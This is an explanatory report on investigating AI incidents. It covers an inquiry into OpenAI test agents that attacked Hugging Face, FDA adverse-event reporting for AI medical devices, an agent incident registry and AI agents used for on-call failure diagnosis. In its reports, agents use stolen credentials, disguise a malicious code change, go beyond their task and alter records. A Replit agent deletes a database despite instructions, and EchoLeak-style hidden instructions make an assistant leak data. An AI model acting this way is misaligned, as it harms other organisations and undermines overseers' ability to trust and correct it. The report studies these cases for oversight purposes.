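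An earlier version of the test had revealed a much larger gap. On their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. Of the 100 messages they sampled then, 15 concerned the attack, and they could trace just three of those to their authors. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with roughly 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the collection held about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI invited the investigators back to study a larger set of transcripts.

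| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could do |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 280 | Begin an analysis, but not draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Decode shared files and study how agents reasoned about ethics, but not judge how sophisticated their cooperation was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Match most messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and follow large joint projects over several days |

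The new transcripts let the investigators correct mistakes as well as fill gaps. They had thought that one name on the board referred to a phase of a joint project. On the third visit, they learned that it belonged to an agent that had coordinated much of the work. While active, that agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board.

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. A report based on that visit would have relied on transcripts from a minority of the agents involved. Those agents might also have been unrepresentative, because OpenAI had selected their transcripts by searching for signs of specific steps in the intrusion. That search would have been more likely to miss agents that mainly helped others.

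### How far to trust the AI analysts

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, including attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents and deceiving people. Its reports ran to well over a thousand pages. The three investigators checked parts of this work by hand but did not have time to read much of the output from several searches.

Wijk and colleagues caught some serious errors in the AI analysts' work, and they expect that others remain. While preparing a chart, one analyst missed a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they could not have covered this much material without AI.

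The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious, partly because other agents had approved the change.

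A more basic problem is that the analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved in the incident. Copies of Sol made up about 5% of the attacking agents, and most of the others were copies of OpenAI's experimental model. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They could have reduced this risk by giving a sample of the transcripts to another company's model and comparing the results. Hugging Face had used another developer's model, though only because commercial models refused.

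Some of the AI-assisted work was easier to check. The transcripts did not include the time of each action, so the investigators used AI to write software that estimated those times from moments when an agent saw the correct time. They tested the software by hiding one of these known times and predicting it from the others. In about 139,000 trials, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the hidden time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The estimates were less reliable where known times were sparse, and the worst was about nine hours off.

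The investigators could run that test because they knew the right answers, but they had no such answers for an agent's motives. To create some, people could read a random sample of passages in full, with enough surrounding context, and record their own judgments before seeing the AI's. The rate of disagreement would give readers a rough idea of how far to trust the AI's other judgments.

### Records within the agents' reach

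Agents had altered a few of the records. The investigators judged these changes minor and obvious, but they could not rule out others that were better hidden.

The agents could also have tampered with the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. They had already gained control of machines running the package server, which probably allowed them to edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely to have affected the copy much, since the agents had little reason to remove messages.

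AI agents might tamper with their own logs, a possibility that investigators at Knight and AWS did not have to consider with the faulty software. An organisation therefore needs to store agents' records where the agents cannot change them, and to copy any other records at the first serious alert. After the alert on 19 July, even a few hours' delay in copying the board could have mattered.

### The dispute over independence

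OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The questions covered the agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation, but not OpenAI's safeguards, how its staff had responded or how training had produced the behaviour.

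OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private version. In return, they could describe the terms of the arrangement and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement, which they said it had not. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in the future had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

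Many readers thought these terms were too restrictive. One commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong argued that *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* could not be called independent, since OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to invite the investigators back. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes. Others replied that OpenAI had invited the team back twice, and that the report was much better than only the company's own account.

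Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, make a similar argument. They point out that everyone known to have examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent, and they want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, as the transportation board can. In its *Oversight letter to OpenAI*, Rep. Casar's office complained that the company had not released the relevant logs and called for Congress to investigate.

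In July, before the visits began, METR proposed that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the most serious AI incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR asked for, much of which its staff did not get.

| What METR proposed | What its staff had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model |
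| Complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts covering just over 90% of the board's activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, as training was outside the agreed questions |

According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. That speed is the best defence of the arrangement with OpenAI. The investigators began work eight days after OpenAI disclosed its role, while the company's own inquiry was still running, and they published within a month. A public agency with legal powers might have taken longer, but it could have pursued questions that OpenAI preferred to leave out.

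The restricted scope probably harmed the investigation more than the redactions did. The investigators could say when OpenAI had removed something important, and their account of the agents is detailed and often unflattering. But they could not ask why staff had let the test continue on 27 June. An agency that could compel answers would be most useful for questions like this, where the company has the strongest reason to avoid outside scrutiny.

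### Three kinds of cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a framework for deciding what an investigation should look for. They adapted it from methods used in aviation and other dangerous industries, and it divides causes into three groups:

- System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training, its standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools.
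- Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular use, such as the task, the available tools and the information the agent receives.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out. The term describes behaviour and does not assume that an agent has a human-like mind.

The groups matter because they lead to different repairs. Researchers reported a flaw called EchoLeak in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the assistant had mistaken the instructions for a genuine request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Better labelling of outside text might fix the first problem but would do little about the second.

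Investigators need several kinds of records to settle such questions. Logs of prompts, outside information and actions show the context, while documentation and a history of changes help identify faults in the system. The model's written reasoning can help with all three groups, though it is not always reliable. Investigators also need to know which tools the agent had, what those tools allowed and what errors they returned.

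Much of this material is sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues do not suggest publishing it all. An initial report could contain a redacted version, while the developer keeps the full records for investigators who ask. They recommend that developers store complete logs for a set period, extend that period when an incident needs investigation, and keep logs longer for riskier uses. They cite Anthropic's policy of deleting business customers' data after 30 days by default but keeping it for up to two years if it detects a violation. Under a 30-day limit, OpenAI would have deleted its records from late May well before the alert on 19 July.

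Applied to the Hugging Face attack, the framework shows where the investigations succeeded.

| Group | What the investigators found | What they could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | The main model was highly persistent, and OpenAI had switched off filters that would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions | How training produced the behaviour |
| Contextual factors | About 30 to 40% of the test's target programs could not be broken into in the intended way; the package server let agents see one another's activity | Whether the agents would have attacked if every task had been possible |
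| Cognitive errors | Agents wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts, and many joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task | How far their written reasoning reflected their real motives |

Hugging Face could have filled in little of this table on its own. It had good records of what the agents did on its machines, but it didn't have their instructions, their reasoning or the history of the model. Its reconstruction was enough for it to replace stolen credentials and repair its systems, which were its most urgent jobs.

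Investigators would have to run experiments to answer the questions in the last column. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on finding out why models misbehave, recommends reading a model's reasoning to form hypotheses, then changing its environment to test them. Here, investigators could recreate the test in a sealed environment and tell half of the agents that nobody would check how they obtained their answers. If those agents stopped looking for clues about the grader, the mistaken belief was probably an important cause; otherwise, investigators would need another explanation.

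Such tests matter because a harmful action alone does not establish a harmful motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that researchers who looked closely at worrying behaviour by AI models have mostly found benign explanations. The agents' reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task, which rules out the most innocent explanation. It is less clear whether they were pursuing a good score, following what they took to be instructions from other agents, or both. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in some situations.

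Nobody could run the experiment on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a reasonable way to contain a model that had broken into another company, but it prevented the most direct test of why it had done so. OpenAI could allow a few investigators to run the model on machines with no connection to any other system.

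Ezell and colleagues' framework has no obvious place for what staff do once a warning arrives. Its three groups cover the agent and its surroundings, and the choices developers make when they build it. An investigator could complete every row of the table and leave out the decision to let the test continue. One of the aviation methods the paper cites has separate categories for organisational influences and unsafe supervision.

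## Databases of adverse events in medicine and AI

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had about 1,300 transcripts of one incident. Most errors by automated systems receive less attention. If anyone records them, it is usually in a short report to a regulator, manufacturer or research group, which may add the report to a database. Databases can cover far more errors than investigators could study in depth, but they include only errors that somebody noticed and reported.

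### Who reports to the US device database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, receives more than two million reports a year of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve a device. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, while doctors, patients and carers may report voluntarily. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists the main duties and deadlines.

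| Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, dangerous malfunctions | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Events that require action to prevent substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer | 10 working days |

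A manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury, so the database covers some near misses. But hospitals don't have to report malfunctions, so if a radiologist notices that a program has overlooked a tumour and corrects the result, the manufacturer may never hear of the error. This is a large gap for AI tools that clinicians are supposed to check, because every error a clinician catches is a near miss.

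FDA staff use the reports to monitor how devices perform, look for possible safety problems and weigh a device's benefits against its risks. A report is not evidence that the device caused the harm, and the agency warns that the reports alone cannot establish how often an event happens or why.

### What the reports leave out

Each report classifies an event as a death, an injury or a malfunction. It also has fields for the date, the place, the reporter's occupation and the type of problem, along with a written description. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. The date was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% of reports about devices in general. The reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. None gave the place, which matters because an AI tool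 that works well in one hospital may work badly in another.

Manufacturers can sometimes combine many events in one summary report. Alyssa Zhou of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues studied 6,308 of these reports, covering 159,503 events between July 2019 and June 2025. According to HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026), 57% of the reports listed no problem with the device or its use, and 55% were submitted after the 30-day deadline. In 423 reports, the manufacturer wrongly entered the number of events as one, which hid 11,902 events, or about 28 per report.

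Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, reports that the FDA announced the end of an older summary programme in 2019 but kept allowing summaries under exemptions it never made public. The agency also openly runs a summary programme for malfunctions. Summaries, which cover multiple events in one report, save work when a problem is familiar, but an analyst who counts reports instead of events will get the wrong total.

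In March 2026, the FDA launched a new system for publishing adverse event reports in real time. The agency planned to move device reports there from its existing database, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE), by the end of May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out that the new system leaves manufacturers' duties unchanged. Researchers may spot a cluster of similar events sooner, but they still won't have a date or description the reporter left out.

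### Reports about AI devices

In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108, or 25%, might involve the AI. Another 148, or 34%, contained too little information to tell. Even if they classified all the other reports correctly, the true share of reports involving the AI could be anything up to 60%.

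More recent work has found similar limits. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Many of the others probably had nothing to do with AI, since these devices can also have a broken cable or a flat battery. But the person filing a report may not know whether a wrong reading came from a sensor or an algorithm.

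The reports also come from a small part of the market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events for 36 AI devices, about 5% of the devices it studied. Babic and colleagues found that almost two-thirds of the reports in their sample concerned two types of product, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor. They warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

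Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an earlier study of 266 safety events, which found that 82% involved problems in acquiring the data the AI needed and only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms. Data problems may in fact be more common, but a failed scan is also easier to notice than a wrong interpretation of a good one.

Recalls, however, show that diagnostic and measurement errors are detected in some AI devices. MedTech Dive reports on a study of 950 devices, 60 of which had been recalled a total of 182 times, most commonly for these errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the FDA authorising the device.

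### Why the number of reports is not an error rate

In 2021, a unit of Johnson & Johnson added AI to TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before that, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Between the change and late 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to Reuters. At least ten people were injured, and most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments.

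That is about nine times as many reports a year. However, if surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. The reports are unconfirmed, and Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. The increase is a good reason to investigate TruDi, but it is not enough to establish that AI made the system more dangerous.

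The number of reports depends on at least four things:

reports = uses × errors per use × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported

Two hypothetical devices show how misleading the result can be.

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Errors per use | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Errors | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors noticed | 50 (50%) | 50 (5%) |
| Noticed errors reported | 20 (40%) | 10 (20%) |

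Device B makes errors 100 times as often as device A but generates half as many reports. Knowing how often each device was used would not solve the problem, because the regulator would still have to estimate how many errors went unnoticed or unreported. (Driverless-car crash reports need mileage figures for the same reason, though a crash is harder to overlook.)

### Errors that clinicians do not see

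A missed finding is especially unlikely to be reported, because nothing visible happens at the time. Suppose a program examines a chest scan and overlooks a small tumour. The radiologist agrees that the scan is clear, and the patient goes home. Two years later, a doctor at another hospital diagnoses cancer. To report an AI error, that doctor would have to obtain the old scan, see the tumour on it and learn that a program had examined the scan.

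Babic and colleagues describe a patient who received a negative result from a program that analyses blood flow to the heart, then developed serious chest pain and needed another scan. This case reached the database, but it might not have if the patient had recovered or moved away.

*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* gives some reasons why staff fail to report problems with devices in general. They may not connect the event with the device, may not know how to report it, or may work where people rarely report anything. AI probably makes the event harder to connect with the device, since the program may have only produced a score or failed to give a warning.

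Even a detailed report may not let an investigator find the fault. Reporters mainly describe the device and what happened to the patient. To reproduce an AI error, an investigator would also need the model's version, the exact image or measurements it received, its settings and its output. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data but declined to explain every case fully. Outsiders could check Medtronic's conclusion with the recorded heart signals and the software, but not from the reports alone.

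The categories also fit AI badly. A program trained mostly on younger patients may perform poorly on older ones while running exactly as its engineers intended, and Babic and colleagues argue that "malfunction" does not describe such a failure well. The "death" category can wrongly suggest that a device caused a death. Their sample contained two reports in that category, both about users of the glucose monitor, and neither description blamed the monitor.

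### How outside researchers tested a sepsis model

Researchers can find missed cases by starting from patients' records instead of reports. Wong and colleagues did this in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt treatment. Epic, whose records software many US hospitals use, had built a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff when the score passed a threshold.

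Wong and colleagues used standard criteria to identify 2,552 stays in which the patient developed sepsis, out of 38,455 at the University of Michigan's hospital, and compared these cases with the model's scores. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 with sepsis. It would have missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%), and 88% of the stays it flagged did not involve sepsis.

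Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but caused more false alarms. But Wong and colleagues also calculated how often the model would score a patient with sepsis higher than one without, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The model did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 76 to 83% in Epic's own figures.

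These results describe one hospital and an old version of the model. In 2022, Epic overhauled the model, changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. The study does not show how well the newer version works.

Incident reports could not have produced these figures. If the model missed a patient whom doctors were already treating for sepsis, nobody had a reason to complain. The model was also part of the hospital's records software and had no FDA authorisation as a device, so the device database was not an obvious place to report its errors. The study included cases that nobody had questioned, as Michigan and Australia could have done by randomly sampling their benefit decisions.

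### Telling patients about an algorithm's part in harm

The reports the FDA requires do not go to the patient. In England, the legal duty of candour depends on the harm, not its cause, so it applies whether or not an algorithm contributed. The hospital must tell the patient what it knows, apologise, explain what further enquiries it will make and follow up in writing. The United States has no general federal equivalent and leaves the matter largely to state law, accreditation rules and hospital policies.

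Some newer laws require providers to disclose their use of AI, which is different from disclosing its errors. Since January 2025, California has required health providers to label messages written by generative AI about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. A patient could receive a labeled message and never learn that a different program had misread a scan.

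Deciding what to tell an injured patient is harder when nobody yet knows whether the software was at fault. Two patients who had strokes after operations with TruDi allege in lawsuits that its AI contributed, and the company that sold the system denies it. A hospital might reasonably worry that mentioning AI would suggest a cause it could not prove. But a patient who does not know that software guided the operation cannot ask about it or request the relevant records. The hospital can avoid both problems by explaining that the surgeon used the software and that it is not yet clear whether it contributed to the injury.

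The duty of candour has little effect on missed findings until somebody recognises the harm. Suppose a hospital learns from a study like Wong and colleagues' that its model missed 1,709 cases of sepsis. It would be wrong to tell all of these patients that AI had harmed them, since doctors may have recognised many of the cases without an alert, but telling none of them could conceal real injuries. The hospital could review a random sample to learn how often treatment was late and whether staff had relied on the model. If delays were common, it would have to check the rest and contact the patients affected, as government agencies had to do with wrong debts.

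### A registry of incidents involving AI agents

Researchers are building similar collections for AI agents, using public sources instead of compulsory reports. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, describe a catalogue of 487 records covering events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They found 602 candidates in 17 types of source, including security advisories, company announcements, legal records and news reports, and merged 115 duplicates. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation.

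Kumar and colleagues separate real harm from demonstrations. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a service for writing software, reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes, which counts as real harm. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. The proportion of records with real harm depends heavily on how each event became public.

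| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| An agent failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Someone reported a flaw to the supplier | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated a problem | 86 | 3 |

In 336 of the 487 records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm. One security website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. Leaving out that website raises the share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Because the share depends on which sources are included, it does not show what proportion of agents, or of their failures, cause harm.

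The same problem affects comparisons between types of agent. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. This gap is weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because 76 of the 83 records about assistants were reported flaws or research demonstrations, which rarely involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole catalogue to give each group the same mix of disclosure types, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. The adjustment removed most of the difference, though some of the groups were too small for the result to be conclusive.

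Kumar and colleagues label missing information as unknown instead of guessing. The extent of the agent's access to tools is unknown in all 487 records. For 390 of them, the sources do not establish whether a safeguard worked. An analyst who treated those 390 as having no safeguard might wrongly conclude that most failures happen to unprotected agents.

A second reviewer checked every record but could see the first reviewer's labels, so the check does not measure how often two people would independently agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Their catalogue excludes eligibility decisions made without generative AI, so MiDAS and Robodebt would not qualify. Each attack campaign gets one record, however many people it affects.

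Even without a rate, the registry can reveal gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests in which an attacker hides an instruction in information that the agent retrieves through a tool. The tests correspond to three of the registry's 12 types of system: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents. None resembles the Replit case, which involved no attacker, so an agent could pass all 1,054 tests and still delete a database by mistake.

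InjecAgent is designed to test a particular kind of attack, so its narrow scope is not a flaw. But a company that relied on it alone would miss the type of failure in 92 of the registry's records. The company could add tests with no attacker, in which an agent has more access than it needs or has to recover from an error.

### One incident in depth or many in aggregate

Sidhu and colleagues distinguish two ways of learning from incidents. Investigators can reconstruct one event and its causes, or they can compare many events to find patterns. The study of the Hugging Face attack took the first approach and established why agents had looked for clues about a grader, which a database entry reading "agent gained unauthorised access" could not have revealed. But one investigation cannot show whether other companies' agents behave the same way.

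Analysts need records that use the same definitions to compare events. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's draft template for reporting AI incidents includes an "end date" field but does not define it. For Robodebt, one official might enter November 2019, when the government stopped raising debts on averages alone, while another might enter the date by which it had repaid everyone. An average duration calculated from such inconsistent dates would be meaningless. Fixed categories reduce such problems but can leave out details that a written description would include, so a useful report needs both.

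Hospitals can combine the two methods under the English health service's proportionate approach by studying familiar incidents as a group and fully investigating only a few. Suppose a hospital receives 300 reports a year about an AI tool, and a full investigation takes 60 hours. Investigating every report would take 18,000 hours, but spending ten minutes classifying each one and then fully investigating five would take 350. Staff could choose the most serious case, examples of the most common problems and one or two cases at random.

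The weakness of this approach is that staff may mistake a new problem for a familiar one. They might record a missed tumour as an ordinary diagnostic error if nobody asks whether a program examined the scan. OpenAI's staff may have made the same mistake when they first saw agents exchanging messages. Including random cases gives investigators some chance of catching such mistakes. An unusual event with severe consequences also deserves a full investigation, even if nothing like it appears in the database.

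Analysts in aviation and public health use past incidents to forecast future ones, and Sidhu and colleagues suggest that AI researchers could adapt their methods. Forecasting how often agents will fail would require data on how much people use them, which public registries do not have. Developers could publish the incidents they find along with the number of tasks their agents attempt, broken down by type and level of access. Outsiders would still have to estimate how many failures nobody noticed, but they could tell whether reports were rising faster than use.

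## AI agents that diagnose failures and respond to them

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used AI models to read records of what had already happened. Some software companies now use AI agents to answer alarms while a failure is still happening. Normally, an on-call engineer has to wake up, find out whether the alarm is real and decide what to do.

### The proposal to put agents on call

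In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), Boris Tane argues that agents should answer alarms first and call a person only when they are stuck. He is building a product that does this, so he has a stake in the idea.

Tane thinks companies set their alarms to go off rarely because each one uses up an engineer's attention. If an agent can look into an alarm for almost nothing, a company can run thousands of checks and follow up small changes, such as its slowest requests taking 3% longer. He describes the process roughly as follows:

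1. An automated check raises an issue.
2. An agent decides whether it is a false alarm. If so, the agent closes it and records its reasons.
3. If the problem is real, the agent tests several explanations at once.
4. If the agent can fix the problem, it runs an existing repair or writes a change to the code.
5. If it cannot, it pages an engineer and hands over the evidence.

Tane isn't entirely clear about how much the agent may do alone. He wants software that "fixes what it can", but he also describes the engineer's job as approving or rejecting a change the agent has written. A company has to trust an agent much more to let it apply its own repairs than to let it propose them.

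He suggests starting with the alarm that engineers most often ignore. For two weeks, an agent with read-only access posts its conclusion before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often the engineers found something the agent missed. This is a safe way to begin but a weak test. If 98 of 100 such alarms are false, a program that dismissed every alarm would be right 98 times and miss both real failures. Engineers who have just read the agent's answer may also lean towards agreeing with it. The test would be stronger if they wrote down their own conclusions first and the team included old alarms that turned out to be real.

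### A diagnosis in under 14 minutes

An Amazon team uses an AI agent to diagnose failures in the servers that connect Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, to the models that answer users' requests. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when replies from one model were stopping partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had narrowed the cause to a software bug or a problem with scaling capacity, confirmed that customers were affected and recommended a next step. The engineer on call replied with one sentence choosing what to do.

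The team's software starts a separate agent for each alarm. The agent sees an index of 107 written playbooks and opens only the one that fits. It investigates Amazon cloud accounts with read-only logins and links each claim to the search that produced it, so an engineer can check the evidence. For ambiguous questions, it consults models from three companies and gathers more evidence if they disagree. Of the agent's tool actions, 96.9% only read data.

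A week earlier, another alarm had seemed to indicate a capacity shortage across a whole model. The agent matched each error to the servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two groups. An engineer could have done this, but probably not quickly, because the records were spread over dozens of accounts.

This is the vendor's own account, and a few well-chosen successes cannot show how often the agent is wrong. Somarouthu claims that a human investigation would not have started at that hour, but Google, for instance, expects an engineer to be working on an urgent alarm within five minutes. The 13 minutes and 35 seconds cover only the diagnosis, and customers' replies could have kept stalling until somebody acted on it.

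Kiro's team saves engineers' corrections and gives them to every later agent. This can prevent repeated mistakes, but a wrong correction would also reach all of them. Somarouthu acknowledges that the software that saves corrections once accepted whatever text was pending.

Anthropic's *Claude on call*, also a company's account of its own product, describes a similar system for failures in building and testing software. When an engineer learned one evening that about 44 tests were not running, the company's model Claude found that they had disappeared after someone switched on a new feature that morning.

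### Four levels of permission

The risk of using such an agent depends mainly on what it may do.

| Permission | Example | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Read data | Search error logs | The agent sees private data or passwords, or slows the system with heavy searches |
| Propose a cause | Blame a database | Engineers lose time or make the wrong repair |
| Take a reversible action | Restart a server | Service suffers until someone undoes the action |
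| Take an irreversible action | Delete data | The harm remains after someone finds the mistake |

Reading is the safest of the four, but it can still do harm. OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets in July 2026, and an agent that has a password may be able to do far more than its owner intended. The share of actions that only read data is therefore a poor measure of safety. If 97% of the 200 actions in an investigation are reads, one of the other six could still delete a database.

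Undoing an action does not always undo its effects. Knight Capital's staff could have reinstalled the code they removed from seven servers, but they could not take back the trades that followed.

A company can estimate how accurate an agent must be before letting it act. Suppose an engineer would restore service in 30 minutes and an agent could do it in 2. If the agent acts wrongly, the engineer still needs the 30 minutes, plus time to undo the agent's action.

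average outage = share right × 2 + share wrong × (30 + time to undo)

| Time to undo a wrong action | How often the agent must be right to beat waiting |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 26% |
| 2 hours | 81% |
| 2 days | 99% |

An agent that can only take actions that are easy to undo can be wrong most of the time and still shorten the average outage, provided that someone notices each failed action at once and the action doesn't destroy evidence the engineer needs. If an action could destroy data that nobody can restore, even an agent that is right 99% of the time may not be accurate enough.

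LeadDev, a trade publication for software managers, recommends widening agents' permissions in stages. Agents first receive the same information as engineers but cannot make repairs. Once they have proved reliable, they share decisions with people. Separate software blocks any plan that breaks an absolute rule, such as a ban on deleting databases, even if the agent has badly misunderstood the failure.

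### How often agents find the cause

In most independent tests, researchers give an agent the records of a failed system and ask it to find the cause. The records include measurements such as memory use, error logs, and traces that follow a request from one program to the next. The cause is hard to find because a fault in one program often produces errors in another.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in a simulated online shop. The inventory service became unreachable but reported no errors, because no requests were arriving. The shopping cart, which depended on it, reported hundreds of refused connections. One agent followed a fixed procedure that never read the logs, and it wrongly blamed the cart. Another agent, free to choose its own searches, found the refused connections, confirmed that the inventory service's traffic had dropped to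 nothing, and correctly identified that service as the cause.

Reported success rates range from about 4% to 87%, partly because the tests use different standards. *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on OpenRCA, a collection of 335 failures, and required them to identify the right component, time and reason. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor with 500 failures and required the exact set of causes. Bi and colleagues checked only whether the first component an agent named was a cause.

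Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) uses 59 tasks based on an IBM benchmark. An agent that misses any of the true causes scores zero on that task. Otherwise, its score is the share of the components it named that were causes. If a failure has two causes and the agent names both along with two other components, it scores 50%. An agent that averages 56% may therefore have found every cause in more than 56% of the tasks.

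| Test | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Five models, mostly from 2025 | 3.9 to 12.5% |
| Fang and colleagues | 11 models | 20.7% on average |
| Artificial Analysis, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, the best at launch | 47% |
| Artificial Analysis, late November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, the best by then | 56.2% |
| Bi and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol, using the coding agent Codex | 87%, averaged over three runs |

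The November figure comes from the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than the leading model, took the fewest steps per task but did not rank in the top three.

The 87% is impressive, since a random guess would be right about 3% of the time in a typical case. But Bi and colleagues had removed cases with several faults, incomplete data or no visible evidence of the fault, and an engineer on call cannot exclude such cases. By the rough calculation above, an agent that was right 87% of the time could take actions that someone could undo within two hours, but not actions that would take two days to undo. The real limit is stricter, because an agent can name the faulty component and still choose the wrong repair. These four tests used recorded data, so they measured how well agents propose a cause, not how safely they act.

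### Common errors in diagnosis

Kim and colleagues found that agents misread the data in 71.2% of 1,675 runs and skipped a relevant component or measurement in 63.9%. In 39.9%, they mistook a symptom for the cause. Adding warnings about these errors to the agents' instructions made little difference.

Kim and colleagues blamed the design that all five models shared, in which one agent directed the investigation but saw only another agent's summaries of the data. Bi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On three mid-priced models, simple set-ups that left the reasoning to the model were right 65 to 77% of the time, compared with 16 to 53% for published agents with more elaborate, fixed procedures. Bi and colleagues have not tested whether those procedures caused the difference.

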